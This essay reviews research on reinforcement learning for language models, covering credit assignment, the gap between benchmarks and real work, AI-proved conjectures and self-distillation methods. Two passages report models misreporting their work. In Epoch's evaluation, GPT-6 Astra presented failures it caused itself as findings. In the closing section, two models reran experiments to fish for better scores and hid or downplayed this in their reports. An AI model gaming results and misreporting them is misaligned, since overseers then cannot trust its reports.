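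Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on which strategies the model happens to try. He asks how models can be world-class at programming competitions and still leave obvious bugs and badly organized code throughout a project. He answers that RL reinforces whatever passes the check. A model can pass by matching the problem to a familiar type and applying the usual method, or by thinking about what would work best. If it already does the first often and the second almost never, training strengthens the first before it can reinforce the second.

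Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model uses a shortcut in 30% of its rollouts and passes 60% of the time when it does. In one rollout out of 10,000, it uses a general strategy that passes 90% of the time. A batch of 512 rollouts will contain about 92 successes from the shortcut, while the general strategy will succeed about once in 22 batches. GRPO gives two successful rollouts in the same group the same advantage, so the general strategy gets no extra credit for passing more often. If the shortcut then grows to 95% of rollouts and everything else shrinks in proportion, the general strategy will appear only once in 140,000 rollouts.

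The outcome depends on the training tasks. On problems where the shortcut always fails, a success from the general strategy would be the only success in its group and would get a very large advantage. Patel suggests that longer tasks might have this effect, because simple pattern-matching won't be enough. But he worries that automatic checks will still be bad at picking out good judgment.

Patel's account fits well with the experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in which RL never led a model to a method it hadn't been taught. RL had no strategy to reinforce there, and a reward carrying more information would not have supplied one.

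The two accounts therefore suggest different remedies. If Ord is right, getting more information from each rollout should make models more general. If Patel is right, that would help only when the model also tried better strategies or the tasks made shortcuts fail. Both could be partly right, and neither has been tested directly in a leading model.

### Work that somebody has to accept

Ord and Patel both predict that a model will do worse in use than its test scores suggest. Epoch AI tests this on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on tasks that require a model to find the relevant context, use software tools and meet the standard Epoch applies to its employees. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks. These ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart,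 2026).

The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better on clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or inferring a style from examples. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

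The models may have met the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that they are 65% of the way to doing the job. On the other hand, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, in which again no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

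The 17-point difference is good evidence that benchmark scores leave out something that matters at work. It isn't evidence that RL caused the omission, because the two models come from different companies, which may have used different data at every stage of training. The evaluation also covers only a few tasks at one research organization.

Programming tests can come closer to real work by grading code as a project's maintainer would. Cognition, a company that makes AI programming tools, launched *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) in October. It grades a change to a program by whether the maintainer would merge it, meaning accept it into the shared code. A change can pass every hidden test and still be rejected because it is hard to read or will cause trouble later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on this test, the highest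 in its comparison. Leading models had already scored above 80% on SWE-bench Pro. The two tests differ in their tasks as well as their grading, so the gap between these scores doesn't measure how many passing solutions a maintainer would reject.

The broadest of these tests, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in 23 kinds of work such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. A typical project took a person more than ten hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Nearly half of the failed projects were below professional quality, and more than a third were incomplete.

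By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that recent progress is confined to tests, because the projects are varied, most are private, and no program grades them. The rise shows that models became more useful, but not that skills spread from mathematics and programming to everything else, since companies could have trained their models on similar freelance work graded by humans or AI. Even the best model fell short of the professional on nearly six in ten projects.

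### Context, reliability and easy grading

Even if RL produced perfectly general skills, there would still be a gap between performance on tests and at work, partly because the model lacks context at work. A test question normally contains everything needed to answer it, but much of what an employee knows is not written down, such as which customer complains about what, why a strange piece of code is there, and what the boss disliked last time.

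OpenAI's record of its own work suggests that context matters a lot. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Programming is one of the subjects that companies train on most, so a lack of programming practice probably doesn't explain the 25%. The work probably depends on a large and unusual body of internal code. Models that learn well from notes, as the newest ones began to do in Epoch's board game, could close some of this gap without any change to RL.

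Reliability is another ordinary explanation. If a job has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently 95% of the time, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. On a benchmark that gives credit for each requirement, the model would still score 95% on average. Someone who has to find and fix the remaining mistakes may save little time, so even a small error rate on each requirement can make the model uneconomic to use.

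Evaluators also choose tasks that are easy to grade, which Hong, Burnham and Bye give as one reason that benchmarks overstate usefulness. They also cite training aimed at the benchmarks, which is Sutskever's explanation, and say that test designers often choose questions to distinguish new models from old ones, without considering whether anyone's job depends on answering them. If the parts of a job that are easy to grade are also the easiest for a model, a test made of those parts will overstate how well the model can do the job, however developers trained it.

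The size of the resulting gap is uncertain. METR, the evaluation group whose task lengths Ord used, measures tasks by how long they would take a person and finds the length at which a model succeeds at a given rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such estimates with company data on real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based lengths are 33 times those from inside OpenAI and 41 times Google's.

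These ratios are probably less precise than they look. Naam estimates the benchmark lengths by converting scores on Epoch's index into METR's units. Researchers at the companies also choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may choose harder ones as it improves. A real task that takes a person three hours may include an hour of thinking about things that only an employee would know. Still, only a very large error in the conversion would remove a 33-fold difference.

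### Is progress limited to tasks a program can check?

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker where they need judgment. When models had to design a new AI evaluation, METR's staff scored the results and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

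Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that critics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He thinks AI is only about two years behind on tasks that are hard to check. One of his examples is a benchmark in which experts and models rate more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The models' ratings have moved steadily closer to the experts', and would match them in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. The remaining gap is consistent with METR's finding that models still perform worse than people.

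His legal example uses long tasks of the kind law firms do. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of them, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. He also quotes the hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin, who called most AI output "garbage" in January. Four months later, Griffin said agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with advanced degrees weeks or months.

Some of Todd's other evidence is weaker. He cites a test of research taste in which models design experiments to improve another model with as little computing as possible. But a program can measure that improvement, so the task is quite close to the ones RL already handles well. He also notes that about a fifth of new books are more than 25% AI-generated and that these bring in about a tenth of revenue. The revenue is evidence that people buy these books, but much weaker evidence that models have learned to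 write good ones.

Todd is right that lower scores don't imply slow progress, and the legal results and the Remote Labor Index are evidence against the claim that judgment has stopped improving. His examples are less useful for deciding whether RL skills transfer. As he points out, tasks can be more or less verifiable, and companies can train models on legal work by having experts write grading rubrics. A model that improves at law this way has gained broader skills because it was trained on a broader range of tasks. Only a comparison with a model that had not been trained on legal work could show how much of its legal skill came from training on mathematics.

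Users now get a very capable model with odd weaknesses. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found Fable 5.2 often as good as an expert but still well behind people in parts of many tasks. He says its weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. Even scores in mathematics and software engineering, the two most heavily trained subjects, don't rise exactly together. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167.

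### Proofs that no training set contained

The strongest evidence against the critics comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) includes the proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

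Earlier that month, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems where even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved with AI that month. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.

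In terms of the earlier decomposition, these results are real solutions to new questions. Memorization alone can't explain them, because nobody had a proof that could have leaked into the training data. A model that recalled every published paper would still have been missing the essential step. A formal proof checker also leaves far less room for the tricks that let a model pass a badly written software test.

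The proofs are also evidence against the idea that RL can only make a model repeat solutions it could already produce, unless those include a proof it might produce once in an astronomical number of attempts. RL's contribution to the achievement is less certain, because the companies also improved pretraining and the software that organizes many attempts.

The skill also extends to different types of problems. The solved conjectures come from distant areas of mathematics and computer science. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI isn't succeeding mainly by searching for a single case that disproves a conjecture.

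But mathematics is where RL has the greatest advantages. Companies have trained on it heavily since the first reasoning models, problems are plentiful, and a program can check the result. Ord expects RL to give models greater depth than the best people in whatever they practice most, which would include mathematics.

Failed attempts also matter less in research mathematics than in most jobs. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a valid proof, 5,000 independent attempts will produce at least one more than 99% of the time, and the proof checker will identify it. A company can't ask for 5,000 versions of a legal strategy and have a program identify the right one. We therefore can't tell from the proofs how far such ability extends to subjects with little RL training and no reliable checker. A similar run of discoveries in such a subject would be much better evidence of broad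 ability, but outsiders would first need to know what the companies had trained on.

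## Can each rollout be made to teach more?

When a program written by a model crashes, the error message often identifies the faulty line. GRPO uses only the score of 0, not the message. If RL is inefficient because it uses so little information from each attempt, researchers could try to use more. They could score each step of a rollout instead of only the outcome, or let the model read what went wrong.

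### Judging steps before the end

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever explained value functions with chess. A player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that the last move was bad. Similarly, a model might spend a thousand steps on one approach to a mathematics problem and then conclude that it won't work. With a value function, training could penalize the choice of that approach immediately, whereas otherwise the model learns nothing until it submits an answer.

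For a pass-or-fail task, a value function *V* estimates the chance of success from the text so far. The advantage of a token is then the change in that estimate:

$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the question plus everything the model wrote before token *t*. At the end of the rollout, the actual reward replaces the estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 30%. A good idea raises it to 80%, an algebra slip lowers it to 10%, and the final answer is wrong. The idea gets an advantage of +0.5, the slip −0.7 and the ending −0.1. These add up to −0.3, the reward of 0 minus the starting estimate of 0.3. The value function changes how the credit is divided among the steps but not the total. GRPO would have penalized the good idea as much as the slip.

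The division is accurate only if the estimates are. Patel recalled a reason to doubt them from the DeepSeek-R1 paper, which is that a long solution can take so many paths that a model may not be able to learn which partial ones will succeed. In programming, for instance, a model often tries a wrong approach, then goes back and changes something, so a rollout that looks bad halfway may still end well.

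Sutskever said this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning" and that he fully expected companies to use value functions, if they weren't already doing so. He suspects that emotions play a similar role in people. He had read about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. But Sutskever doesn't think value functions would fix what he considers the fundamental problem, that models generalize much worse than people. He said that anything RL can do with value functions, it can also do without them, "just more slowly".

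A similar method uses a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step of a solution, for example by judging whether a line of algebra follows from the one before. The separate model takes up extra memory, and the model being trained can exploit it by writing steps that merely look convincing, which is much easier than faking a final answer that is checked against an answer key.

### Finishing the same rollout several times

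Developers can also estimate the value of a partial rollout without training a second model. They cut the rollout off, have the model finish it several times, and count how often it succeeds. VinePPO, an earlier algorithm, values intermediate steps this way. But every estimate requires the model to generate more text.

In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) limit the extra compute by cutting each rollout only once, after 90% of its reasoning. The model then writes eight continuations, and their average reward replaces the rollout's original reward. Each continuation needs only the last tenth of the reasoning plus some room for the answer, so the eight together roughly double the compute spent on rollouts.

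The NVIDIA researchers first used this procedure to test how well a pass or fail reflects the reasoning behind it. They took short rollouts that had correctly answered hard mathematics problems and had the model regenerate the last tenth. The new endings reached the correct answer only 74% of the time on average. Some of the original successes must therefore have been partly luck, yet GRPO would have reinforced them at full strength. Conversely, the reasoning in many failed rollouts often led to the right answer on another try. The mismatch between result and reasoning was largest for short rollouts. This may explain why rewarding brevity tends to reduce accuracy, since it favors answers that the model reached by guessing.

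Averaging eight results instead of using one cuts the random error in the reward by a factor of about 2.8, which makes each rollout's score more reliable. But the method still applies that single score to every token, so it barely improves credit assignment within the rollout.

With a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, the method scored 95.4% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 91.5% for GRPO. The exam has 30 questions, so the gap is just over one question. On the 2025 AIME, the lead was 4.6 points. With a Qwen model of the same size, it was 2.3 points in 2025 and 1.0 in 2026. The results in programming were less consistent. On version 6 of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, the method came 0.2 points behind GRPO with one model. With the other, it came 2.0 points behind a version of GRPO that used eight times as many rollouts. For both their own method and GRPO, Qian and colleagues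 chose the checkpoint with the best total on the same tests that they report, so all these scores are probably somewhat high.

The new method usually ended with a better model than GRPO, but it saved compute in only two of the four experiments, assuming each of its updates takes twice as much compute as a GRPO update. GRPO took 30, 45, 44 and 45 updates to reach its best scores. The new method took 30, 18, 16 and 30, which is equivalent to 60, 36, 32 and 60 GRPO updates.

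Cutting the rollout at 50% or 75% worked nearly as well as cutting it at 90%, but training with a cutoff of 25% or less left the model worse than when it started. A continuation from that early in the rollout reflects the difficulty of the problem more than the quality of the rollout.

### Finer scores and older results

A language model acting as a judge can also provide intermediate scores. An ordinary judge outputs a single score, such as 15 out of 20, and often gives two quite different solutions the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose the judge gives 15 a probability of 60% for both solutions, and gives the remaining 40% to 16 for the first and to 14 for the second. An ordinary judge would score both solutions 15, but the weighted averages are 15.4 and 14.6,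 which favors the first. The method also averages over several criteria and repeated judgments.

The scores tend to rise as an agent gets closer to finishing a task, so they can serve as a rough value function. Using them as rewards made RL about 1.8 times as sample-efficient for a robot-control model, where the ordinary reward is a single success or failure. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on mathematics, it made RL only about 1.1 times as sample-efficient.

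The judge is also wrong quite often. When it compared successful and failed attempts at the same computer tasks, it ranked the successful one higher 77.5% of the time with 20 score levels, up from 73.1% when it used only the top choice. This accuracy is helpful for picking the best of several attempts, but using the judge as a reward is riskier because RL would reinforce whatever it overrates.

Developers can also keep a record of old results. GRPO compares each rollout only with the others in its group, even if the model attempted the same task in an earlier pass through the data. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, keep two running counts for each task, α for successes and β for failures. After *N* new rollouts with *S* successes, the counts become

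$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda\alpha + S, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \lambda\beta + (N - S)$$

and the estimated pass rate is α / (α + β). The discount λ, between 0 and 1, makes older results count for less because the model has changed since then.

Suppose both counts start at 1, λ is 0.5, and two of the first eight rollouts succeed. The counts become 2.5 and 6.5, for an estimated pass rate of 28%. If all eight rollouts fail in the next pass, the counts become 1.25 and 11.25, and the estimate falls to 10%. GRPO would learn nothing from that second group. Here the counts carried over from the first pass help set an expected reward of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so each failure is worse than expected and gets an advantage of about −0.33. The method needs almost no memory, because it stores only two numbers per task instead of the old rollouts.

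The estimate lags when a model improves quickly, but when a model changes gradually, the reduction in random error outweighs the lag. With eight rollouts per task, the method beat GRPO on six mathematics tests by 3.4 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 2.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. On three general reasoning tests, the gains were 10.1 and 8.3 points. It is odd that better training on mathematics would help more with general reasoning than with mathematics. A difference in how well the models kept to the answer format could produce this pattern, so the mathematics gains are a safer measure of the method's benefit.

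The reweighting that Tajwar and colleagues tried on ImageNet also helps language models learn more from rare successes. If one rollout in eight succeeds, dividing by the group's average reward gives the successful rollout an advantage of 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. On reasoning tasks, models trained this way needed up to 20 times fewer attempts than GRPO-trained models to reach the same chance of solving a problem, provided a perfect checker could pick out the correct answer.

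### Rereading a rollout with the error in view

An error message can contain far more than one bit of information, and language models are already good at using such messages. When a user pastes one into a conversation, the model often returns a corrected program. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which turns this ability into a training signal.

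The model first attempts a task and receives feedback from the environment. The same model then gets a new prompt containing the question and the feedback. The algorithm doesn't have it write a new answer, but computes the probability it now assigns to each token of the original rollout. Hübotter and colleagues call the model with this longer prompt the self-teacher. If the self-teacher gives a token a lower probability than the model originally did, the token looks like a mistake in light of the feedback.

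The advantage formula follows from trying to make the two sets of probabilities match. At one position in the rollout, let *p*(*v*) be the probability of token *v* without the feedback and *q*(*v*) its probability with the feedback. SDPO minimizes the KL divergence between them, summed over all positions:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The algorithm holds *q* fixed, so that the model moves toward the self-teacher and not the other way round. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters is then

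$$\nabla \text{KL} = \sum_v p(v) \log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \, \nabla \log p(v) + \sum_v \nabla p(v)$$

The last sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their total can't change. To reduce the divergence, training moves in the opposite direction from the gradient, which reverses the sign of the logarithm. What remains is an ordinary policy gradient with a new advantage:

$$A^{\text{SDPO}}_t(v) = \log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}, \qquad A^{\text{GRPO}}_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

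The GRPO formula, shown here without the division by the standard deviation, gives one number for the whole rollout *i*, while the SDPO formula gives a separate number for each position and also for tokens the model considered but didn't write.

One of the paper's examples asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The table below compares two tokens from that answer, `return` and `+`, with the closing bracket that should have replaced the `+`. The probabilities are invented, and the GRPO column assumes that two of eight rollouts succeeded.

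| Token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 90% | 90% | 0 | −0.25 |
| `+` | 80% | 10% | −2.08 | −0.25 |
| `)`, which the model did not write | 20% | 90% | +1.50 | none |

GRPO penalizes the harmless `return` as much as the incorrect `+`. SDPO leaves the probability of `return` unchanged, makes `+` much less likely, and makes the correct bracket more likely, even though no rollout has yet contained that bracket. This takes little extra computation because a model can score existing text far faster than it can generate new text.

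Many tasks return only pass or fail. For these, SDPO uses a successful rollout from the same group as feedback for the failed ones, so the self-teacher can compare a wrong solution with a right one. If every rollout in the group fails and the environment gives no message, the self-teacher gets no extra information.

### What SDPO gained

On version 6 of LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 27.9% to 48.8%, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the rollouts. It also beat the 40.5% listed for Claude Sonnet 4 on the public leaderboard, but that comparison is hardly fair because Hübotter and colleagues trained and graded their model on the same 131 problems. They used half of each problem's tests as feedback and the full set for the final score. The result is good evidence that SDPO learns a given set of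 problems faster than GRPO, but much weaker evidence about its performance on new problems.

The experiments without error messages did use separate test questions. On science questions and a tool-use task, SDPO averaged 70.2% across two models and GRPO 66.6%. (Averaging the individual task scores gives closer to 70.0% and 66.8%.) Over 70% of this advantage came from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. In the other nine comparisons, SDPO was about one point better on average, and GRPO scored higher in three, including both in biology.

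More precise credit explains only part of SDPO's improvement in programming. SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged its advantages over each rollout, so that every token got the same one, and it did better still with a separate advantage for each token. The kind of feedback also mattered. After 60 updates, a model trained with only error messages scored 39.9%, one with only successful rollouts 42.6%, and one with both 48.3%. Adding the model's original attempt to the self-teacher's prompt lowered the score to 44.5%, because the self-teacher then tended to stay close to that attempt.

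SDPO depends on the model's ability to use the feedback it gets, so it works better in larger models. It barely helped the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO on an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. SDPO also needs a self-teacher that changes slowly or not at all. When the self-teacher changed in step with the model, training eventually broke down, and the best score was only 36.1%. The best score was about 50% when the self-teacher was updated slowly and 48.8% when it was frozen at the starting model.

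Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on problems that the model almost never solves, where GRPO has no successes to learn from. They chose nine programming problems on which 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution, and let SDPO update the model on one problem at a time, using the error messages from its failures. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. Only SDPO solved one of the problems, after 321 attempts. The self-teacher couldn't solve most of these problems even once at the start, so the useful information must have built up over many small corrections.

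This is a small test, and the nine problems were ones that at least one of the compared methods had solved. Still, the result is an exception to the rule that RL can't begin until the model succeeds, because an error message from a failed attempt can move the model closer to a solution before it has found one.

### Stronger teachers and written criticism

SDPO adapts an older method, on-policy distillation, in which the teacher is a different, stronger model. The student generates a rollout, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token. The student thus gets detailed feedback on situations it actually encounters, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions never trains it to recover from its own mistakes.

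This method is attractive for a small model when a good teacher is available, because the teacher may have knowledge that the student lacks and could not gain by rereading. But a company training the best model in the world has no stronger teacher. The two models may also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. A self-teacher avoids both problems, but its only advantage over the student is the extra information in its prompt.

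Feedback can also come from a person or a model that writes a critique. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, study critiques that are available during training but not afterward. They found that the obvious approach, rewarding both the model's first answer and a second answer it writes after reading the critique, improves the second answer but hardly changes the first. The model learns to respond to criticism, which doesn't help users who want a good first answer.

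Their first remedy trains the model to give its revised answer at the first attempt. Song and colleagues use the average score of the first answers as the baseline for the revisions. If a quarter of first answers are correct and every revised answer is, each revision gets an advantage of +0.75. With the average score of the revised answers as the baseline, each would get 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. Their second remedy trains the model to predict the critique, so that it can learn from every failure and later criticize its own drafts.

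Both methods beat ordinary GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. The writing results are notable because stories have no answer key. Compared with SDPO, the first method needs an extra rollout for each revision, but it gives the model a complete corrected answer to learn from. Both methods also need useful critiques, and writing those is much harder to automate than running a program and copying its error message.

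### When the self-teacher knows too much

Self-distillation has often failed in mathematics. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied SDPO to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The self-teacher could see a full correct solution. Scores fell by about 40% on the 2024 AIME and about 15% on another competition test, while GRPO raised both slightly.

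Kim and colleagues argue that a model that can see the solution has no reason to doubt itself. They gave the model 100 problems and counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" in its answers. Without help, its answers averaged 182 of these words and 13,054 tokens. With the full solution in the prompt, they averaged 9 of these words and 1,873 tokens. A student that copies this confident style loses the habit of stopping to reconsider, but it doesn't have the solution that made the confidence reasonable.

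They also fine-tuned the same model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its 2024 AIME score fell only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, when it had written the answers unaided, but fell to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in view. Every answer in both sets was correct, so the damage must have come from how the model reasoned. However, the answers in the second set were also about a sixth as long, so learning to skip steps may have done as much harm as learning not to express doubt.

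Hübotter and colleagues had described the same change in style as an advantage. In one of their examples, a model trained by GRPO used 5,549 tokens on a chemistry question, wrote "Wait" 25 times and got the answer wrong. The SDPO version answered correctly in 764 tokens. Both groups could be right about their own tasks. The chemistry questions resembled one another, so a model could learn what to do and had little need to hesitate, while competition mathematics varies much more. Kim and colleagues found that giving the self-teacher only the written-up solution, without the reasoning that led to it, reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

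Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested a related method on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their self-teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model and is given a reference solution instead of feedback on the attempt. For three Qwen3 models that already reasoned at length, the average score on four sets of competition problems fell from 53.5% to 50.7%, and answers became 18% longer. More training usually made the results worse, in programming as well as mathematics.

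Qwen3 models can either answer directly or reason at length first, and one arrangement that combined the two modes did help. When the student trained in the direct mode and the self-teacher used the longer one, the student's score with long reasoning rose to 56.2%. It still rose to 55.4% when Li and colleagues took the solution out of the self-teacher's prompt. Less than a third of the gain therefore depended on the solution, and the rest came from exposure to the other reasoning style. Their training covered only the first 1,024 tokens of each rollout, while the finished answers averaged about 18,000, so the experiment is a limited test of how self-distillation affects long reasoning.

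### Why a better teacher may not help

There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that a small step toward a better self-teacher can make the student worse. They use a problem with three possible outcomes, one excellent, one mediocre and one bad. The following numbers are made up to fit their argument:

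| Outcome | Reward | Student | Self-teacher | Student after a small SDPO step | Student after a small step by their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 60% | 14% | 15% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 39% | 45% |
| Bad | 0 | 40% | 39% | 47% | 40% |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 0.376 |

The self-teacher is much better than the student on average and gives the bad outcome slightly less probability, yet the SDPO step makes the bad outcome more likely. SDPO uses the ratio between the student's and the self-teacher's probabilities for each outcome. This ratio is by far the largest for the mediocre outcome, which the self-teacher almost never produces, so the step greatly reduces that outcome's probability. Much of the removed probability goes to the bad outcome, to which the student and self-teacher assign nearly equal probability.

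In this example the setback is temporary. If the self-teacher stayed fixed and training continued, the student would eventually match it and earn 0.605. In real training the self-teacher changes with every new piece of feedback, and usually as the model changes, so the student may never match it.

A second proof shows that SDPO can miss bad early decisions. SDPO compares the two sets of probabilities one position at a time and takes the text up to that point as given. If an early choice causes trouble that only becomes visible much later, SDPO corrects the later tokens and may leave the early choice unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which this kind of training settles at an average reward of 1/3, while training that traces the trouble back to the first step reaches 2/5. SDPO's detailed credit is therefore still incomplete, and it can find a wrong token in a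 line of code more easily than a wrong plan for the whole program.

Their own method, DistIL, changes both. It raises each token's probability in proportion to the probability the self-teacher gives it, so a small step mixes a little of the self-teacher into the student. If the self-teacher is better than the student, the mixture is too. This guarantee assumes that the step doesn't change which situations the student gets into, and that the student can represent a move in the self-teacher's direction. DistIL also passes later disagreements back to the tokens that led to them.

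In their tests on four sciences, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. The GRPO scores are identical to those Hübotter and colleagues published, so they probably don't come from new runs. On LiveCodeBench, the model scored 48.2% with DistIL, 46.7% with SDPO and 40.5% with GRPO. SDPO's lead over GRPO there is close to the one in the original paper, which is some confirmation from a second team, although with the same model and settings.

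Agrawal and colleagues also trained on 738 mathematics problems that a smaller Qwen model had failed 512 times in a row. GRPO left the models' performance unchanged, as expected. DistIL, which learned from reference solutions, improved the models, and SDPO did nearly as well on the larger one. These gains are hard to reconcile with the heavy losses that Kim and colleagues saw. The two studies used different starting models and training problems, and nobody has yet identified which difference determines whether self-distillation helps or harms.

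Some researchers are combining self-distillation with ordinary rewards. Li and colleagues describe one method that uses GRPO for correct rollouts and self-distillation for failed ones. In another method, the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the self-teacher sets only the size of the change. This should prevent the worst outcomes, since the self-teacher can no longer push the model away from a successful rollout. Hübotter and colleagues tried a weighted average of the advantages from the reward and from self-distillation. It helped their weakest model a lot and slightly held back the stronger ones.

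All these tests of self-distillation used models with at most 8 billion parameters. SDPO's gains grew with model size, but Hübotter and colleagues leave large runs on many tasks, frontier models and long agent tasks to future work. These experiments don't show whether the method would stay stable in a 100,000 GPU-hour run like Khatri and colleagues'.

### Could a model have invented it?

Epoch AI used SDPO to test whether AI can do this kind of research. In its evaluation, InnovationEval, a model must invent a training method that improves on a strong baseline as much as a recent human invention does. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

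Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Sol's method also seems to have come from existing work that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and recognized that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report omitted them. The same selection effect makes small gains in published RL research hard to trust.

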